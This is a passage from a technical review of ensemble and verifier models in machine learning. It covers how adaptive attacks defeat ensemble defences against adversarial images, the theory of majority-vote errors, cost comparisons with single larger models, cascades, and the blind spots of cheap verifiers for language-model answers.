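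Suppose four models have straight decision boundaries, each at a distance of 1 from a photograph. If the boundaries coincide, a change of size 1 crosses all four. If they are at right angles, the smallest change that crosses all four is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, by Pythagoras' theorem, and for nine such models it is 3. Crossing three of the four boundaries, which is enough to win a majority vote, requires a change of √3, or about 1.7. A joint attack is impossible only if some boundaries face in opposite directions, so that moving towards one means moving away from another.

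This is only a rough guide, because real boundaries are curved and a joint attack must also make the models predict the same wrong label. But it shows why the nearly perpendicular gradients that Wei and Liu rely on make such an attack harder without preventing it.

### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how much larger a change has to be to fool a combination of defences. They tested three combinations:

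- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the probability vectors differ too much, using the same L1 distance as XEnsemble.
- An ensemble of specialists has one classifier for all ten digits and 20 others that each cover only some of them. Low agreement among the classifiers signals an attack.
- The third combination joins three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and flags an image if any of them does.

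The table gives the average size of the successful changes, measured in the same way as the certified radii.

| Defence | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, fooling the whole feature-squeezing system took a change only 23% larger than fooling its strongest part. On CIFAR-10, the search found smaller changes against the whole system than against one of its parts, colour reduction. An image that fools the whole system must also fool the classifier after its colours are reduced, so the search against that part had evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked. Such measurements give only an upper limit on a defence's strength, since a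 better search may find a smaller change.

The attacks also defeated the signals that these systems use to detect them. The altered CIFAR-10 images looked less suspicious than the originals, with an average L1 score of 0.168 compared with 0.225. In the attack on the specialists, every classifier that could vote for the attacker's chosen digit did, so a system that required unanimity would have accepted all of these wrong labels.

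He et al. suggest that combining detectors helped so little because adversarial images transfer between them. The detectors used different methods, but images made to evade one also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair, so their failures were far from independent.

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to label ordinary images correctly but disagree on images with random noise, hoping they would also disagree on adversarial examples. The ensemble flagged 68.1% of CIFAR-10 images altered by one strong attack. That attack used full knowledge of the networks to cause errors but did not directly target the agreement check.

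When an iterative attack targeted both, the share of images flagged fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, but the share that the networks classified correctly rose from 8.0% to 26.4% because the attack had to pursue two goals. In both cases, the published figures imply that about half of the attacked images got a wrong label that the system accepted. The training forced the attacker into a trade-off, but it left a high error rate even under fairly simple attacks. It also made the system oversensitive, which then flagged 39% of images with harmless random noise.

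### XEnsemble's own test

Wei and Liu also tested XEnsemble against better-informed attackers. They used six targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and teams of four models. The partly informed attacker knew the target model and two of the five verifiers.

| The attacker knows | Team | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | – | 96.2% |
| Target model and two verifiers | Drawn at random for each input | 84.2% |
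| Target model and two verifiers | Fixed | 60.5% |
| All the models | Random or fixed | 0% |

Random choice helped against the partly informed attacker because most teams contained models the attacker had not prepared for. If each team consists of the target model and three of the five verifiers, only three of the ten possible teams include both exposed verifiers. Once the attacker knew all the models, random choice made no difference, because an image that fools the whole pool fools every team drawn from it. All of these rates include flagged images.

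Wei and Liu find the results encouraging because the test left out the input-cleaning step, the pool was small, the teams were not chosen by kappa, and the fully informed attack took more effort than an attack on the target model alone. They expect a larger pool, regular additions of new models and randomised cleaning to help.

The attacks did require larger changes to the image and more time. The reported measure of image change is the square root of the usual distance, so it understates the increase. In the usual distance, the change needed by the change-minimising attack, when aimed at the most likely wrong class, rose from about 0.21 to 0.53. This is a factor of about 2.5, close to the √6 ≈ 2.4 that perpendicular boundaries would give for six models. But a change of 0.53, spread evenly over the image, is only about 2.4 brightness levels per pixel value. The time per image rose from about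 6 to 12 seconds, and even the slowest of the six attacks took less than eight minutes.

A larger pool would increase the required change, but probably slowly. Under the same simple geometry, doubling the required change takes four times as many models. Choosing teams by kappa would not help once the attacker can fool every model in the pool. New models would help only until the attacker can obtain or imitate them.

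Input cleaning deserves a proper test because XEnsemble combines several filters that an attacker would have to overcome together, but the evidence for the individual filters is discouraging. XEnsemble's CIFAR-10 filters include a 2×2 median filter, which He and colleagues had already tested. They found that the average change needed to fool a classifier was 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it.

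Randomised processing has also failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports on a system that blends each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its designers measured about 57% accuracy under an attack meant to account for the blending. A better attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved without blending.

### What a reliable flag would imply

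*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that flagging attacked images and repairing them are closely linked tasks, even though flagging doesn't require finding the correct label. A system that either flags or correctly labels every altered image within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels every altered image within ε/2, without flagging any. However, the new classifier may be far too slow to use.

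Suppose a system labels a certain photograph of a horse correctly and, for any change up to size 2, either flags the result or still answers "horse". An attacker makes a change of size 1, and the system flags the altered image. The new classifier then works as follows:

1. It searches all images within a distance of 1 of the altered one for an image that the system does not flag.
2. It outputs the system's label for that image.

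The search must succeed, because the original photograph is within that distance and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most 1 + 1 = 2 away from the original, so if the system accepts it, the label must be "horse". The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. If a classifier is reliable up to ε/2, a system that flags every input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2 detects or withstands changes up to ε, though it may flag more ordinary images.

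The result can be used to check whether a claim about flagging is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to handle 75% of images correctly for changes up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes up to 1.45, when the best known classifier achieved 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. None of the papers on those 12 detectors claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

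This does not prove that those 12 claims were false. The search in step 1 is usually impractical, so a good detector could exist without yielding a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power, and the construction requires no extra data. The proof also needs a distance measure under which the combined size of two small changes is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure of a sticker, the area it covers, does not meet this condition.

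Results for systems with proved guarantees match the theorem closely. A certified classifier achieved 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel value, and a certified system that could also flag inputs achieved 37% against changes of up to 8. Flagging should therefore let a system withstand changes about twice as large, but a claim of much more than that needs strong evidence.

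### Training models to have different weaknesses

XEnsemble chose its verifiers from models that already existed. Several research groups have instead trained the members of an ensemble together, so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the others:

- ADP, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), encourages the members to differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes.
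- GAL trains the members to have gradients that point in different directions.
- *DVERGE* (2020) isolates the fragile image features that each member relies on and trains the members to have different ones.
- *TRS* (2021) makes the gradients differ and also makes each member's output change more gradually as the input changes.

ADP's designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 1% of its range. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested ADP with changes of the same size, and accuracy fell to 0%. Most of the drop came from letting the original kind of attack run to completion. ADP had appeared slightly more robust than a leading network trained on adversarial examples, which was a warning sign.

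Two other ensembles in the same re-test did almost as badly. One gave each member a different two-way grouping of the classes, so that their combined outputs would work like an error-correcting code. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to less than 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Its accuracy under attack was only 1.5%.

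The experiments in *DVERGE* compare several of these methods as the attacks become larger:

| Method | No attack | Smallest attack | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, five members | 93.2% | 11.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| GAL, five members | 91.1% | 32.2% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE, five members | 91.9% | 47.7% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, three members | 81.4% | 71.4% | 59.1% | 44.1% |

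DVERGE was better than the earlier methods, but accuracy still fell quickly unless the members also trained on adversarial examples. That training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about ten percentage points.

These methods work better against attacks designed for other models. In one set of tests, attackers made their images to fool a separate ensemble of three networks. On CIFAR-10, TRS kept 45% to 50% accuracy, GAL 29% to 36%, and ADP less than 2%. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that in three-member ADP, DVERGE and TRS ensembles, no member was robust by itself, even though attacks seldom transferred between members.

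Standard attacks can miss these weaknesses. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu) found that such attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer. The problem is wider than ensembles. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences have lived up to their claims, because weak attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

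A more recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence that combines predictions from different layers of one network, using noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence had made adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find, but had not removed them. These figures come from a corrected version of the evaluation, because an earlier version contained a bug that made the changes to the images ten times larger than the defence allowed.

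### Ensembles of robust members

Ensembles do better when each member is also trained on adversarial examples. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an ensemble of four such models had 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 43.9% for its most robust member. On unattacked images, the ensemble scored 87.6% and that member scored 79.1%.

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer version called collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). It trains three networks on images altered to fool the whole ensemble. Training penalizes each network if its output changes between an image and the altered version, and the penalty is larger for images on which the other two networks disagree. Such images tend to lie near the ensemble's decision boundary, where the third network's vote can settle the result.

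The penalty grows with the difference between the probabilities that the other two networks give to the correct class. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is 0.4, and CEAT's more robust setting multiplies the penalty by e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4. If they are equal, the multiplier is 1.

Li and colleagues also combined the older methods with adversarial training and tested them all with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8 brightness levels.

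| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 36.1% | 15.8% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 39.1% | 18.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 44.3% | 18.9% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 51.8% | 27.7% |

CEAT's weighting accounts for little of its lead over the older methods in the table. Under PGD, the strong iterative attack, CEAT scored 59.3%, compared with 58.4% without the weighting and 56.4% without any of the added penalties. The older methods scored between 42.6% and 48.7%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the underlying training, in which each network learns separately from attacks on the whole ensemble. Using networks of different depths, or adding a fourth identical network, raised CEAT's AutoAttack score by only about one percentage point.

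These results are much better than 0%, but CEAT still mislabelled almost half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and nearly three quarters of those from CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is also a general test, so an attack designed for CEAT might lower its scores further.

### When secrecy and random teams help

Keeping the verifiers secret protects a system only if the attacker can't build good substitutes. XEnsemble's CIFAR-10 verifiers were ready-made public models that an attacker could also download. Even if the models are private, an attacker who knows the training method can train an independent copy of the whole ensemble, a threat that *DVERGE* considers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a similar attack, in which the attacker finds images that fool a synthetic model and uses them against the real defence. An attacker can also craft images against several models at once, which makes the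 images more likely to fool unfamiliar models, as *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* explains.

Secrecy therefore helps most when the verifiers differ from anything the attacker can obtain, for example because they were trained on private data. An operator also has to plan for leaks. In XEnsemble's test, exposing two of the five verifiers lowered a fixed team's success rate from 96.2% to 60.5%.

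Random choice has a different weakness. The table shows how often a three-model system accepts a wrong label when one altered image can make a given number of the models give the same wrong answer.

| Models that one image can fool | Majority vote | One model chosen at random | Unanimous vote, otherwise flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Two | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

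Choosing one model at random is better than a majority vote only in the middle row, where the attacker can fool most of the models but not all. It is worse in the first row. Requiring unanimity is at least as safe in every row, but it lets an attacker trigger flags at will, which could overwhelm the people who review them.

Choosing a member at random can also make an ensemble look safer than it is. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* tested ensembles of three models, trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS, that picked one model at random for each input. An attack designed for random ensembles was consistently more effective than a leading standard attack, by a large margin for DVERGE and TRS.

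Random choice protects a system only if the attacker can't keep trying. XEnsemble's random teams failed on 15.8% of images when the attacker knew two verifiers. If every altered image had that chance of success against each newly drawn team, submitting it ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.842¹⁰, or about 82%. Some images might never succeed, so the true figure could be lower. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting repeated submissions of similar inputs, and it matters less where one failed attempt exposes the attacker. Where neither applies, random teams mainly delay the attack, whereas a certificate from randomized smoothing holds even if the attacker knows every model and how the system generates its noise.

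## Are several verifiers better than one stronger model?

Checking a classifier with three verifiers of the same size takes four times as much computation as running the classifier alone. With the same amount of computation, the operator might be able to run one larger model that makes fewer mistakes than the classifier and verifiers together.

### Predicting the gain from a vote

The tandem loss of two models is the probability that both are wrong on the same input, whether or not they give the same wrong label. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) uses it to bound a majority vote's error rate. Let W be the share of a team's members that mislabel a given input. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least ½, in which case 4W² is at least 1. The vote's error rate is therefore at most four times the average of W² over all inputs. That average is the probability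 that two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, are both wrong.

In a two-class task, exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong, so

tandem loss = average error rate − ½ × disagreement rate

Therefore, if two teams have the same average error rate, the one whose members disagree more has the lower tandem loss. With more than two classes, the formula has to exclude disagreements in which both models are wrong.

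The factor of four covers the worst possible case. Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, measured the actual factor for many image classifiers. They conjecture that it stays below 4/3 for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly, and all but one of the networks of this kind that they tested were below it. This gives an estimate for a team of N models, which simplifies to

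error rate of the vote ≈ 4/3 × (t + (e − t)/N)

Here e is the members' average error rate and t is the average tandem loss of two different members. Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from shared errors. A developer can measure e and t on three models and then decide whether to train more.

The table applies the formula to two teams on a two-class task. Every member is wrong on 10% of inputs.

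| Team | Two members disagree | Both wrong | Vote of 3 wrong | Vote of 5 | Vote of 10 | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | 8% | 6% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| High disagreement | 14% | 3% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.0% |

In the first team, three members barely improve on one, and a single model with a 7% error rate would beat the team however many members it had. The second team would need four members to beat that model. The older bound doesn't help with this comparison, because it allows an error rate of up to 21% for a vote of three in the second team.

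On five combinations of network and dataset, the estimates from three models were close to the true error rates of larger teams. In other cases, the formula can be quite inaccurate. For the earlier example of three models with the same hard inputs, it gives 8.3% instead of the correct 5.8%.

### Matching an ensemble with one larger network

The formula compares a vote only with its own members. *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles of image classifiers with larger single models. An ensemble of two EfficientNet-B5 networks matched the ImageNet accuracy of one EfficientNet-B7, using 20.5 billion operations per image instead of 37 billion. Among small networks, single models did better than ensembles that used the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because small networks err mostly from being too simple, a weakness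 every member shares, while the errors of large networks come mostly from chance differences between training runs, which averaging reduces.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles have more reliable confidence or better results on unfamiliar inputs than a single model of equal accuracy. They found no evidence of either advantage.

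In the ensembles Abe and colleagues tested, members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain about those images. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the members disagreed about equally on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that predicted about as well. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer set of similar photographs. The ensemble members therefore disagreed largely on images where a bigger network would do better.

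The test on unfamiliar inputs used 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. A single network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones almost exactly. The same relationship held for ensembles, even when they combined networks of different designs.

These comparisons match the models on accuracy but not on computation. Computation grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so the wider network probably needed more of it than the four small ones combined. The comparisons also used new or corrupted photographs rather than attacks, so they don't show that one large model would resist an attack that fails against a diverse ensemble.

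*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) supports the sceptical view with a proof. It studies simplified networks that train only their last layer and have more adjustable weights than training examples. An infinitely large ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and finite ensembles come close to a single network with the same total number of weights. The spread of the members' predictions measures how far each is from the infinitely wide network's prediction, and that distance does not necessarily reflect a lack of data.

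### When the ensemble catches up

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared pairs and triples of language models with one larger model, matching either the total number of parameters or the training computation. Most ensembles had a higher loss, which means they tended to give the correct next piece of text a lower probability, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

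They split a model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging removes and a part that all members share. In one family of models, their fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the first part by about 31% and the second by about 42%. The benefit of a larger model therefore shrinks faster than the benefit of averaging, and ensembles should eventually outperform larger single models if both trends continue. Some already did on specialised data such as chess games and music notation. The size of the shared part is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much of the total loss is unavoidable.

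Ensembles also do well when training data are scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. They predict from fitted curves that making a single model ever larger would reduce the loss to 3.43 at best, while adding ever more 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble would reduce it to 3.34. An ensemble of three such models already had a loss below 3.43.

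They then trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The small model suits an operator who only wants accuracy, but it can't replace the ensemble for verification, which relies on disagreement between the members' predictions.

Sharing part of the training is another way to save money, but it reduces diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models which share the first half of their training have about 63% less spread than fully separate models. Small add-on modules trained on top of one finished model differ from each other even less.

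### What votes cost in practice

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to twelve language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. They recorded both accuracy and price.

| System | Accuracy | Cost for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 88.3% | $5.92 |
| Vote of all twelve | 88.0% | $60.60 |
| Best of the six smaller models | 86.8% | $0.84 |
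| Vote of the six smaller models | 85.1% | $12.91 |
| Best team of four | 89.4% | about $18 |

The six smaller models together cost more than twice as much as the best single model, and their vote was about three points less accurate. The team of four beat the best single model by 1.1 points, but Nananukul and Kejriwal picked it after seeing the results on the same questions. A team chosen in advance would probably gain less.

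The team cost three times as much for a gain of 1.1 points, but the difference in price was small in absolute terms. It spent about $12 more and answered about 34 more questions correctly, or roughly 37 cents per error avoided.

Voting did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

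In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 67 models from 21 developers. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best one unless the system had a good way to tell which model suited each question. Correlations between the models' errors also failed to predict how often all the language models would fail on the same question. In open-ended mathematics, a statistical model that included these correlations predicted 2.3% of questions, but the true share was 5.2%.

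Choosing a team's members well helps without adding much cost. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), teams selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable teams on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the difference was about 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions. The largest difference was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse teams also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that test and got 1.2 fewer right.

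### Calling the stronger model only when needed

An operator can use both a team and a stronger model in a cascade, which runs cheap models first and calls an expensive one only if a check suggests that their answer is doubtful. This works like flagging, except that the flagged input goes to a stronger model instead of a person.

The check can be a single model's confidence. Wang and colleagues built a cascade of this kind that matched EfficientNet-B7 with 5.4 times less computation on average. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, use agreement instead. Several small models label the input, and the system calls the larger model unless enough of them agree. As a fraction of the cost of always using the large model, the average cost is

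k^(1 − ρ) × γ + d

where k is the number of small models, γ is the cost of one small model relative to the large one, and d is the share of inputs passed on. The value of ρ is 0 if the small models run one after another and 1 if they run fully in parallel. (One formula in the paper has k^ρ, which contradicts its own definition and is probably a misprint.)

With three small models and 20% of inputs passed on, the costs are:

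| Cost of one small model | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 of the large model | 26% | 22% |
| 1/5 of the large model | 80% | 40% |
| Same as the large model | 320% | 120% |

The last column applies to waiting time, but not to electricity or the price of three calls, since running models in parallel doesn't reduce either. A cascade therefore saves money only if the small models are much cheaper than the large one. At the September 2024 prices that Kolawole and colleagues list, three small language models together cost $0.58 per million tokens, and a much larger one cost $5.00. At those prices, and with equal amounts of text, a cascade would save money if it passed fewer than 88% of queries to the larger model.

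The cascade's error rate is at most the large model's error rate plus the share of inputs on which the small models agree on a wrong answer. In the arguing machines experiment, the two networks agreed on a wrong label for 10.7% of images, so a cascade that began with them would mislabel at least that share, no matter how good the large model was.

### What a cheap verifier misses

In another kind of cascade, a cheap model (the "student") answers each query and a separate verifier accepts or rejects the answer. Queries with rejected answers go to a stronger model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured the verifier's blind spot, the share of the student's wrong answers that it accepts. They tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on mathematics problems and hid the correct answers from the verifier.

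The share of errors that one cheap verifier missed, its blind spot, grew from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. Better students make more convincing mistakes. They also make fewer of them, so more errors don't necessarily get through. For example, if a weak student gets 60% of answers wrong and the verifier misses 12% of those errors, 7.2% of all answers are undetected errors. If a stronger student gets 10% wrong and the verifier misses 55% of those errors, the figure is 5.5%.

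On harder problems, replacing the cheap verifier with a stronger one reduced the share of a student's errors that were missed from 42% to about 5%. The stronger verifier rejected 46% of all answers, which Rajput and colleagues see as giving back the cascade's savings. But the student was wrong on 39% of the problems, so even a perfect verifier would have rejected that many. Only about 9% of all answers were correct ones that the verifier rejected. Most of the lost savings therefore came from using a student that was too weak for the task.

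Rajput and colleagues also retrained students on corrected versions of their rejected answers, hoping to need the stronger model less often, but the students got worse. In one test, the true error rate of the answers that users would receive ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier-based estimate stayed near 3%. To avoid being misled, an operator can check a random sample of accepted answers against independently established correct answers.

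Retraining failed on real models, so the researchers simulated a system in which it works. A simple classifier learned a ten-class task over eight rounds, and the verifier accepted every answer within a fixed blind region. The error rate levelled off at 25% because the errors in that region never became training examples.

Using four verifiers with different blind regions, and rejecting an answer if any of them flagged it, reduced the share of missed errors from 0.76 to 0.40 and the lasting error rate from 0.25 to 0.14. This required four verifier calls per query. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth reduced the lasting error rate only to 0.22.

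In the simulation, the four verifiers had independent blind regions, which an operator can't count on with real models. The simulation also didn't test whether one stronger verifier would have been a better use of four calls. In the measurements on real models, a single stronger verifier removed most of the blind spot, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### The running costs

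Training happens only once, but every verifier has to run on every input. XEnsemble with input cleaning can need nine verifier predictions per image, and the largest version of MASKS can need about 100,000.

Running the models in parallel saves time, but the system still has to wait for the slowest one, as *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out. If a target model takes 20 milliseconds and three verifiers take 15, 20 and 60, the answer arrives after 60 milliseconds in parallel and 115 in sequence. Running in parallel also requires enough memory to hold all the models at once, which a phone or other small device may not have.

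The choice of models in an ensemble can matter as much as their number. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans, reports that the choice of programs strongly affected both performance and carbon emissions. Each extra model also needs updates and security checks. Replacing one changes how often the models agree and how often they are right when they agree, so the operator has to measure both again.

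Human review can cost more than computing. XEnsemble's best-kappa team flagged 1.92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. At that rate, a service with a million inputs a day would flag 19,200, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 160 hours a day. A cascade avoids most of this review if a stronger model can settle the flagged cases.

Verifiers are easiest to justify when errors have serious consequences and inputs are few, as with medical scans or industrial inspections, or when the results can wait overnight. They also make sense when the operator can't replace the target model, perhaps because it is part of a certified or commercial product. A stronger model can still serve as the verifier then, and the operator should test it alone before using several. For a high-volume service where mistakes do little harm, a better single model or a cascade is usually the better choice.
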